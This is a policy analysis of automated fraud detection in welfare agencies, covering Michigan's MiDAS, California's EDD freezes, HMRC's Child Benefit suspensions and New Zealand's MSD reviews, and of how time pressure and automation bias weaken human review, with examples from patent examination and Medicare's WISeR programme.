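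The claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. After that, MiDAS sent her a demand for the overpayment, the penalty and interest. If she did not pay, it arranged for the federal and state tax authorities to hand over her tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer then told the agency that she had left voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account, which she did not answer. Because she had not replied, the agency found a year later, 23 months after her last benefit week, that she had committed fraud. It charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails from time to time, since she was no longer claiming. The judge noted that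 her testimony suggested she had known something about the debt earlier than she said.

### Where staff came in

| Stage | What MiDAS did | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Opened a case when records disagreed | Open a case themselves |
| Questionnaire | Generated and sent it | Nothing |
| Finding | Applied the logic trees | Make the finding, using the same logic trees |
| Collection | Sent monthly notices, set up payment plans, intercepted tax refunds | Take calls, agree payment plans, start taking wages |

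A claim could therefore pass through every stage without anyone opening the file. The consultancy CSG Government Solutions had instead advised that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. This design would still have favoured the software's recommendation, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree but not to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on the claimant.

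Claimants who called about a debt often reached people who could do nothing about the finding. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that Debra Singleton, who ran the overpayment collection unit, had no power to stop collection. When callers asked about a decision or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

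### Fewer staff and five times as many suspects

MiDAS replaced a mainframe about 30 years old. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, one aim was to save money by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. If the agency had cut every part of its staff by a third, each remaining employee would have had seven and a half times as many suspects. This estimate is crude because most of the staff never handled fraud cases, but it shows why the agency had little prospect of checking the new findings by hand. The agency also had a financial reason to let them stand, because the findings and fines raised the money it held from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

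The agency also still had work left over from the old system. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation that drew on internal records and judges' decisions, reported that MiDAS could not read some of the data the agency had transferred from the mainframe, or documents that claimants had faxed in and staff had scanned into a separate archive. In September 2014, CSG reported that tasks from the old system made up 33% of the agency's workload and were more complicated than new ones. CSG expected the backlog to continue. Meanwhile, MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007.

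FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better. The auditors re-examined its phone service in a follow-up published in February 2020. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reports that they sampled 311,186 calls from August 2018 to June 2019, of which 66,461, or 21%, went into a queue. 28% of callers, presumably of those in the queue, hung up. The agency had promised better service in 2017, and the pandemic had not yet increased claims.

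### The state checks its findings

Under pressure from the federal Labor Department, a member of Congress and a lawsuit, the agency began to review the cases. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked so far were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) put that batch at 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The 93% became the best-known figure about MiDAS, and people often apply it to all of the findings, but it covers less than half of them.

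The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for the state's review of 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had not appealed. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and reviewers reversed 85% of them, or about 34,200. MiDAS had started the other 22,589 and passed them to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44% of those, or about 9,900.

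If the early batch is part of the 40,195, reviewers must have reversed about 75% of the cases they reached later, so the first batch was not typical. The 85% is the better figure for findings made by computer alone. The grouping is uncertain, however. The agency put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000 in May 2017 and at 22,589 three months later, so it probably reclassified some of them.

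Reviewers checked whether the agency had overpaid the person and, if so, whether the person had tried to commit fraud. In some cases they contacted the claimant or asked the employer for a weekly breakdown of wages. The state said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. These people might still owe the overpayment, but they no longer owed the penalty, which was usually much larger.

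The re-review also gives a rough idea of how many cases the agency could have reviewed from the start. In about the first four months of 2017, its staff reviewed 14,454 cases, roughly 170 per working day. MiDAS and the examiners had produced an average of about 145 fraud findings per working day. The 2017 rate somewhat overstates the agency's earlier capacity, because reviewers could reverse many cases quickly once a common fault was known, and by then the agency had made the work a priority. Even so, the comparison suggests that the agency could have checked each finding before sending the notice.

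### Why so many findings with staff involvement were wrong

The 44% matters more than the 85% to an agency that relies on human review, because it covers cases in which a person took part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained many of these reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had checked 14,454 of the cases and reversed 6,872.

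In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages over all the weeks in it, so a person who lost a job halfway through seemed to have hidden earnings afterwards. Robodebt involved the same error over a longer period, but here it led to accusations of dishonesty. The Labor Department later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to do so, and some of the reversals may therefore have cleared people who really had worked while claiming benefits.

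Excluding the averaging cases, 1,924 of 9,506 findings were reversed, or 20%. In most of these reversals, the agency had lacked information when it decided. It obtained new facts from the claimant in 15% of all reversals, and in another 7.5% the information had arrived after the decision. Together these make up about 1,550 cases. A phone call or a few more weeks might have settled many of them.

These figures are weak evidence that staff made mistakes because they were rushed, since the state did not publish how long anyone spent on a file. Even with more time, examiners would still have had to apply the logic trees, which treated a missing reply as fraud. The staff involvement that the agency counted may also have been slight. In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, a staff member had opened the cases, but the later stages, some of them seconds apart, were marked "batch", meaning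 they were automatic. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

The fall from 85% to 44% also does not measure what staff contributed, because the cases sent to investigators may already have been different. If MiDAS sent them the claims with the strongest evidence, the rate would have been lower even without human judgment.

Caseload probably mattered earlier, when the agency chose its rules. Averaging earnings saves staff from chasing employers, as it did in Robodebt, and a default finding saves them from tracking down people who do not reply. Both shortcuts reduce handling time, but they also remove the step at which a reviewer would have learned that the suspicion was wrong. An agency that writes such shortcuts into its rules can have a person review every case and still repeat the computer's errors, so it has to check what reviewers are allowed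 to consider as well as how many it employs.

### The hearings queue and the 30-day limit

In April 2014, six months after the launch, an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The worker had reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. Other judges wrote similar decisions that summer. Each decision corrected only one case, and the agency let MiDAS continue for more than a year.

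A graph in the state auditors' February 2016 report, covering June 2013 to the summer of 2015, shows that the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld the agency in 8% of fraud cases and 21% of other cases. Not all of the remaining fraud cases were victories for the claimant, because judges modified or dismissed some and sent others back to the agency for further work. The agency told FOX 17 that it had made changes in 2015 to improve the link between MiDAS and the judges' case system.

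Fraud cases can have made up only a small part of that queue. The state counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that were appealed and 62,784 that were not, an appeal rate of about 7%. Even if all 4,955 had been waiting at once, they would have accounted for less than a fifth of the queue. Most of the rest must have been disputes over other decisions, such as denials of benefits.

MiDAS lengthened the queue for those people too, because the missing records affected refusals as well as accusations. In May 2015 a supervising judge returned an appeal from June 2013 without a hearing because the agency could not reproduce its decision from the old computer. Deb Fragel, who represented claimants, told FOX 17 that people took time off work for fraud hearings, which were supposed to be in person, and then the judge dismissed the case. The dismissed cases took up hearing dates that other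 appellants were waiting for.

Most of the accused never appealed. Judge Lawson found that many people learned of the fraud finding only after the 30-day appeal period had passed, because the agency made errors in notifying them. The notices did not mention that people with good cause could appeal late. Mendyk had moved, and the agency sent the questionnaires and findings to her old address. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, and she said she learned of the findings only in 2017. She accepted that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had mistakenly reported the wrong wages.

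An office that set its review staff by the number of appeals would have planned for only the 7% of cases that were contested. The time limits on appeals kept the queue shorter than the error rate justified. If everyone whose finding the state later reversed had appealed in time, the judges would have had about 44,000 more fraud cases on top of a backlog already over 26,000.

### 2.1 million fraud investigations

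By 2021 the agency's staff had to review every accusation of fraud, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). During the pandemic, between January 2020 and 8 December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. It closed 99.9% of the referrals after a manual review. It closed 72.7% of the investigations, partly using rules in MiDAS, and about 800,000 were open at the end of that period.

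The 800,000 figure is higher than 27.3% of 2.1 million, which is about 573,000. It may include cases from before 2020 or use a different count.

The agency had 76 investigation staff and moved all of them, along with their head, to the benefits division to speed up payments, according to Aric Nesbitt, a Republican state senator and critic, in *Nesbitt statement on UIA audit*. If they had stayed and shared the work equally, each person would have had about five referrals per working day, with about an hour and a half for each. Each would also have had 38 investigations a day, which would have left less than 13 minutes per investigation even with no referrals to handle. With a staff of that size, the agency could finish most of the investigations only by closing them automatically.

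The agency had not paid out on nearly 80% of the open cases, which limited the state's loss. But any genuine claimant among those roughly 640,000 had to wait for a decision without the money, as did people whose payments California froze. From 2013 to 2015, the agency had dealt with excess cases by issuing findings that nobody had checked. Now that it needed a person for each accusation, the excess stayed in the backlog. An open case is less harmful than a false finding of fraud because it carries no penalty and the claimant can still win, but it can leave someone without an income for months.

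The auditors' report, published in December 2023, focused on lost money. The agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). It also did not refer 90% of a sample of fraudulent claims to law enforcement.

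In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had already resolved the problems the audit raised or was addressing them through reforms. It cited charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered, and blamed an "antiquated" computer system. In its detailed response (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023), the agency explained that it had never programmed MiDAS to handle most fraud questions specific to the federal pandemic schemes. On those claims, MiDAS could decide only fraud questions about pay, full-time work, or whether the person was able and available to work.

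That explanation is plausible, though the agency had owned the system for six years before the pandemic. After an earlier audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency argued in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had pressed it to get money out quickly. It had reassigned staff to the claims backlog and halted collection while appeals were pending, a protection that people accused in 2014 did not have.

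### Lawsuits and a new computer system

Claimants sued in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*, and the agency announced a settlement in February 2017. The state agreed to suspend collection, review the automated findings, and make permanent its practice of leaving fraud decisions to staff. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. A class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. In July 2017 a state appeals court dismissed it because the claimants had filed too late. Many of them had also missed the deadline to appeal the original fraud findings. The claimants appealed the dismissal, and the state eventually settled for $20 million. According to the AI Incident Database, the settlement covers only people whose pay or other assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015.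 Claimants will get back more than the state wrongly took, after waiting nearly nine years, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's science and public policy programme (STPP, 2024).

Cahoo's case took even longer. In 2021 Judge Lawson ruled that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people that it was accusing them of fraud, but he did not decide how much this had harmed the plaintiffs. He let the claims against the two companies and two former agency leaders continue. The claims against officials were before a federal appeals court in 2023.

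The agency hired Deloitte in April 2023 to replace MiDAS. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reported a price of $78 million over ten years and a planned completion date of 2025. After a delay, employers began using the new system, MiUI, in February 2026, and claimants began using it on 9 November. The old online portal is permanently offline, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026).

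State officials told Briscoe (*Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026) that they want to automate routine work so staff can give more attention to complex claims. That is a sensible use of staff, but the cases left to them take longer, as HMRC found when simple queries moved online. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took 586,921 calls and approved 307,648 claims in 2025, according to its *UIA 2025 annual report highlights progress toward a better unemployment insurance experience* (2026).

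The rules also give claimants more ways to make mistakes. Since July 2026, claimants have had to report three job-search activities a week instead of one. The agency's director warned in The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026) that those who do not may have to repay benefits. The changes also let judges combine some appeals into a single hearing, which should save hearing time. However, people can now apply more often to be excused from repayment, which will add to the agency's reviews.

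Under MiUI, claimants must also confirm that they are still eligible every week instead of every two weeks. During the changeover, some people may receive notices saying that they confirmed late, because of the shutdown or the new schedule. The agency has asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly. It says its staff will review each case individually, and it expects to find in most cases that the person was not late or had a good reason.

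## Payments stopped before anyone looks at the case

Most claimants in Michigan's pandemic backlog of fraud investigations received no money while they waited. An agency with more cases than it can check has to decide whether to keep paying people in the meantime. Continuing payments risks giving money to people who are not eligible, while stopping them leaves eligible people without money until someone reviews their case.

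Suppose 10,800 cases are waiting, each worth £100 a week, and 60% of the claimants are eligible. Continuing to pay costs the agency £432,000 a week in wrong payments, some of which it may recover. Stopping withholds £648,000 a week from eligible people. The agency's accounts show the wrong payments as a loss, but the withheld money hardly appears, because the agency owed it anyway and will pay it later as arrears. If a claimant gives up, the agency may record a saving. Continuing to pay therefore gives the agency a financial reason to hire reviewers. If it stops paying, the pressure to hurry has to come from calls, complaints and bad press. Arrears also don't make up for everything claimants lose. *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) lists bank fees, debt and missed rent among the effects of even a short interruption.

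### California: 1.4 million claims

California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, was far behind on claims before it froze any accounts. In late September 2020, more than 1.6 million claims were unpaid, according to *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (2020), a briefing by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. That month, EDD told Bank of America, which issued its benefit debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts over suspected fraud. State auditors, whose findings the California State Assembly published, concluded that EDD had no plan for unfreezing the accounts of legitimate claimants.

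The bank later told lawmakers that it had identified about 345,000 fraudulent claims worth about $2 billion, KPBS reported. The number of claims is so close to the number of frozen accounts that the bank may have been counting those accounts, in which case some of the claims were only suspected of being fraudulent.

The larger freeze came at the end of December, when EDD suspended 1.4 million claims and told 1.1 million of the claimants to prove their identity through ID.me, an online identity-checking company, and Thomson Reuters. According to a Legislative Analyst report described in CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), EDD stopped the payments without warning after it and a contractor flagged these claims as possibly fraudulent. It is unclear how many EDD staff were available to check them, but there were probably few, because new claims were still arriving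 at about five times the normal rate that January (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021).

Claimants therefore had to do much of the work to reopen their claims. So many tried at once that the rush caused further delays and EDD extended a deadline, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. By then, hundreds of thousands of people had gone at least a month without benefits.

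Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives EDD's count for 18 February 2021, about seven weeks after the freeze. Around 409,000 people had verified their identity, and 71,000 had given up or failed. About 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to verify. EDD classed 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud.

At least 37% of the 1.1 million had therefore passed the check after losing their payments. The check confirmed only their identity, so some of them may have been ineligible for other reasons. The unopened emails are harder to interpret, because a criminal using a stolen identity would probably ignore the request, but an honest claimant could easily miss a single email. If everyone who had not finished the check was genuine, the share who were genuine would rise to 86%.

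The Legislative Analyst concluded in 2022 that EDD's anti-fraud measures had denied benefits to many legitimate claimants. *LAO Report Details Astounding Failures within Newsom Admin’s Unemployment Department* (Grimes, 2022) describes a second report that year, which estimated that EDD had probably improperly denied 1 million workers. That figure covers the whole pandemic, so it does not measure the freeze.

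### The UK: 23,794 Child Benefit claims

HMRC, the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which usually only UK residents can claim. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. In August 2025 HMRC began a large-scale check of claimants against the Home Office's air travel data. It opened enquiries into people who appeared to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad and immediately stopped their payments. The letter asking them for proof of residence also told them that the payments had stopped. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

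HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend child benefit, but those staff relied on records that could not show where a family lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the data included people who never travelled. One family did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also left out journeys by ferry, by train and across the Irish land border, so a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned.

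In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the parent was still working in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches before anyone lost money. HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had been suspended, so more parents had their payments wrongly stopped.

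HMRC had also replaced the pilot's form with a 14-page form of 73 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and it believes most of the group had. The Home Office also searched five years of travel by mistake, instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

The auditors published weekly figures for new and open enquiries. Subtracting the week's change in open enquiries from the number of new ones gives the approximate number HMRC closed that week.

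| Week beginning | Opened | Closed (approx.) | Calls handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3,607 | 185 | 1,131 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 256 | 1,486 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 321 | 2,156 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,508 | 2,798 |
| 27 October | 743 | 4,989 | 3,205 |

In the first three of these weeks, HMRC opened 12,230 enquiries and closed about 760. Parents had a month to reply, so some gap was unavoidable, but HMRC committed itself to thousands of decisions before it knew how quickly its new staff could make them. It saw the problem in mid-October, when calls rose and newspapers and MPs took up the complaints. It then stopped opening enquiries, set up a dedicated phone team and let parents confirm their residence by phone.

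HMRC also trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. Those families would have kept receiving their payments if HMRC had run the same check before suspending them.

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 8,829 other claimants as eligible, bringing the eligible total to 14,156, or 59% of those suspended. It had found 9,010 ineligible, or 38%, and the remaining cases were still open. Some sources give much lower figures for wrong suspensions. An early HMRC letter gave 3,673, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives "over 8000", which excludes families whose payments were restored through payroll records.

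The 59% may be slightly too high because confirming eligibility by phone required less proof. But HMRC's procedure was to end payments to people who did not reply, so its 38% probably includes some eligible parents who missed the letter or could not bring themselves to fill in the form.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. It had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The remaining 7%, about 1,000 families, had waited at least two months by then. At 2026–27 rates a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so it would miss about £360 over eight weeks. HMRC backdated the payments, and by April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

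Since resuming the scheme in March 2026, HMRC has written to parents before suspending payment. It suspends payment only if the parent has not replied within a month, and the parent then has another month to respond before HMRC decides. HMRC has also moved the payroll check back to the start, added ferry and rail data, and shortened the form. It opened 50 enquiries a week at first, then 100 from late April.

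### New Zealand: payments stopped despite a reply

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) wrote to people before stopping their payments, but some who replied on time still lost them. A law passed in 2025 requires MSD to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. The reviews began in March 2026 and will cover about 330,000 people a year.

According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2025), software sends the request and renews the payment if the person reports no change. If the person does not reply, the software suspends the payment and later cancels it. Staff must handle any reply that reports a change. People get at least 20 working days' notice, and without a response the payment "automatically stops at review date", according to the ministry's *Appendix 1*, a table of the design.

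The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change, but its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that about 80% did. MSD had carried out about 137,000 reviews by 10 September. If nearly all the people reviewed replied, staff had to handle roughly 110,000 cases in six months, as many as the forecast implied for a full year.

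More people also used paper than MSD had planned for, and only about 46% submitted their reviews online, according to Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days*. A software update then disrupted the emails that told people they had a letter waiting, so more of them contacted staff.

Replies piled up while the deadlines still applied. Tom Evison, 84, handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before his deadline, but MSD still stopped his Disability Allowance. A separate error stopped his Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement. Together, the two stoppages cut his fortnightly income by about NZ$200. MSD repaid him the following week, according to Oliver (2026), in *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’*.

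MSD found that the backlog had caused it to suspend 2,460 people's main benefits, and it owed them NZ$390 each on average. It also suspended supplementary payments, such as help with housing costs, for 11,990 people, who were owed an average of NZ$140. Some people are in both groups, so the two figures cannot be added. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due and cost the claimant nothing. MSD cleared the backlog in mid-August, but it did not say how long the average suspension lasted.

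Another 16,270 pensioners and veterans wrongly lost their Winter Energy Payment because MSD had left an exemption out of the law, not because of the backlog. MSD had meant the payment to continue when someone missed a review. The software applied the law correctly, and extra reviewers would have had to do the same. A staff member queried the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began, but senior managers did not learn of the full problem until 13 August.

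The other suspensions followed from paperwork delays, which the automatic stop turned into lost income. MSD blamed its workload forecast, while the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blames the loss of hundreds of MSD jobs and a hurried law. The union has an interest in that explanation, but both could be true, since a low forecast and a smaller workforce have the same effect on a queue. With enough staff to open each reply before its deadline, the same software would have done much less harm. The design was also at fault, because a claimant whose reply went unopened had no more protection than one who never replied.

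MSD had to go through about 51,000 files by hand to find out how many people it had harmed. Meanwhile, the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had told Parliament he was confident that nobody had lost payments through processing delays. He apologised the following week (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*). If MSD had kept paying by default, the backlog would have caused overpayments, and MSD would have had a direct financial reason to count them.

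### The agencies' case for stopping first

The argument for stopping payments before review is strongest in California. EDD paid out $114 billion between March 2020 and mid-January 2021. It had confirmed 9.7% of that, about $11 billion, as fraudulent and was investigating another 17%, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions*. When a criminal uses a stolen identity, the agency cannot recover the money from the person named on the claim, who is also a victim. Advance warning might also have encouraged criminals to empty their accounts.

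A short freeze was therefore defensible, particularly because genuine claimants could prove their identity quickly if the service worked. But EDD had already seen the results of freezing accounts without a plan to reopen them in September, and three months later it froze four times as many.

HMRC's argument for suspending payments first was weaker. It pointed out that 61% of the enquiries in its pilot had found an ineligible claim, and that it already suspended payments first in smaller exercises. It expected eligible parents to face only a "small additional administrational burden". The rollout caught proportionately more eligible families than the pilot, and the burden on them was often large.

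The money at risk was also small. If each of the 9,010 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, so waiting a month for a reply would have cost about 3% of the savings, even if HMRC recovered none of the extra payments. On the same assumption, each month of suspension withheld about £2.8 million from the 14,156 eligible families.

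Continuing to pay until each enquiry closed would have cost more. HMRC took until January or February to finish most of the enquiries into ineligible claims. Four months of payments would have cost about £7 million, which would have given HMRC a reason to work faster.

A third argument is that people ignore requests unless money depends on the answer. Few parents attended the phone interviews HMRC offered in its pilot, and a yearly review that claimants could safely ignore would achieve little. The argument supports stopping payments to people who do not respond, as HMRC now does, but not to people whose replies are waiting in the agency's queue.

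In New Zealand, MSD owed about NZ$2.5 million in arrears for the backlog suspensions, and it owed that money whether it paid on time or late. If it had kept those payments going, it would have risked only overpaying people whose new circumstances reduced their entitlement, and it could have tried to recover that money later. The government expected the wider automation package, which included the reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years.

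According to Hickey, MSD's standard requires a person to review any automated decision that a client challenges. A client whose payment has stopped gets this review only after losing the money, and the challenge adds work for staff who are already behind. MSD expects the annual reviews to take less staff time after the first year, once its records are up to date. That is plausible for the benefits already covered, but the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* would extend the reviews to more benefits, whose records may be just as out of date.

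## Review that becomes a formality when time runs short

An agency with too many cases can avoid both a backlog and a freeze on payments by having its reviewers work faster. Waiting times stay short and a reviewer still signs off on every file, but the reviewers catch fewer errors. Managers cannot see this in the usual statistics on closed cases and average waits.

### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is the total reviewer time divided by the number of cases. The twenty reviewers in the earlier example together have 9,600 working minutes a day and need 80 minutes to handle a case properly. Suppose they must finish every case on the day it arrives, and that opening the file and recording the result take an unavoidable 15 minutes per case on average.

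| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Minutes left for judging it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 65 |
| 300 | 32 | 17 |
| 600 | 16 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 3.2 | none |

When the caseload rises from 120 to 300 a day, time per case falls by 60% and time for judgment falls by 74%. At 600 cases a day, a reviewer has one minute to think about each case, even though the office has no backlog.

Some results also take longer to record than others. Suppose confirming a decision takes ten minutes of paperwork, while changing it takes 40 because the reviewer has to write reasons and correct the award. At 300 cases a day, she exceeds the 32 minutes she has for each case whenever she changes a result, even if she spots the error at once. A reviewer in a hurry has a reason to choose the result that takes less work.

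### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

Granting a patent usually takes examiners at the US Patent Office less work than refusing one. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to refuse it has to allow it.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, measured what happens when examiners get less time. The patent office sets the hours by the application's technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner gets 19.7 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex, the hours fall from 45.1 to 23.4.

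The two researchers used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions. They compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, which controls for some examiners being stricter than others. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners were not simply getting better applications.

As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, they searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer refusals for obviousness, which take the most time to justify. Their grant rate rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less often. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall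 by about 14 points.

Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. At the top two steps, examiners also gain the power to sign off their own work, and less supervision could make them more lenient. Some earlier promotions cut the hours without changing supervision, which helps to separate those two effects. But in a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) cautioned that separating the effect of experience from that of promotion is very difficult, especially at the lower grades. They also assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If junior examiners refuse too many good applications, some of the later grants are improvements.

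Frakes and Wasserman's later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), addresses part of this. It compares American decisions with those of the European Patent Office, which has similar legal standards and a reputation for careful examination. The comparison covers "secondary" patents, which protect features such as a drug's dosage or the way a patient takes it. After one promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. In 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary patents rose. That change involved no promotion, so neither experience nor weaker supervision can easily explain the improvement.

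The time these examiners had for each application fell by about half over a career, but they still had at least ten hours. When a benefits office starts using an automated data match, its reviewers' time per case can fall by more than half in a month, leaving them only minutes. The patent studies are therefore good evidence that reviewers become less careful as time shrinks, but they cannot be used to estimate how many errors an agency's staff will miss at three minutes a case.

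Time pressure may also work against the person whose case is under review. Patent examiners under pressure favour the applicant because granting is the default. Where software has already flagged a claimant, the default is often to uphold the flag. The review step that consultants recommended for Michigan's MiDAS had this bias, so a hurried examiner would have tended to confirm accusations of fraud.

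### Checking a computer's answer

Software's answers also influence the reviewers who check them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on security software that AI both produces and tests, cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people supervising a system that is usually right stop checking it properly. Experts did this as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Naito adds that reviewers are especially likely to miss rare errors, so a more accurate system can make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

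Ghanem borrows a model from software engineering to show why two checks may protect less than they seem to. Let b be the chance that the software gets a case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. Both vary from case to case. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when reviewers tend to miss errors in the cases where the software tends to make them. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are easy and half are hard. The software is wrong in 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. Averaged over all cases, the software's error rate is 10% and the reviewer's miss rate is 30%, so an agency that multiplied these averages would expect 30 wrong decisions to get through. The actual number is 46, including 45 in hard cases.

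Time pressure makes this worse because hard cases need the most time. As an illustration, if it raises the share of errors missed in hard cases from 50% to 80% and doesn't change the share in easy ones, 73 wrong decisions get through. According to Ghanem, showing the reviewer the software's verdict before she has formed a view also increases the overlap, because she tends to adopt its assumptions. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap directly, by comparing how often reviewers miss the software's own errors with how often they miss planted errors.

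### Medicare's AI prior authorisation programme

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers six states and 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as electrical nerve stimulation. Doctors in those states can ask for approval before treating a patient, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Six private companies, one for each state, use AI to assess the requests.

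CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Approvals need no such review, and CMS wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since they see the cases in which a mistake would deny someone care.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for the programme's records and published them in September and October 2026. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. That is at least 330 per working day. If clinicians had spent half an hour on each refusal, the two companies would have needed about 21 of them full time, plus more for the requests that clinicians approved. At three minutes each, about two would have been enough. Neither EFF's account of the records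 nor CMS's answers about safeguards include the number of clinicians or the time they spent, so these sources don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

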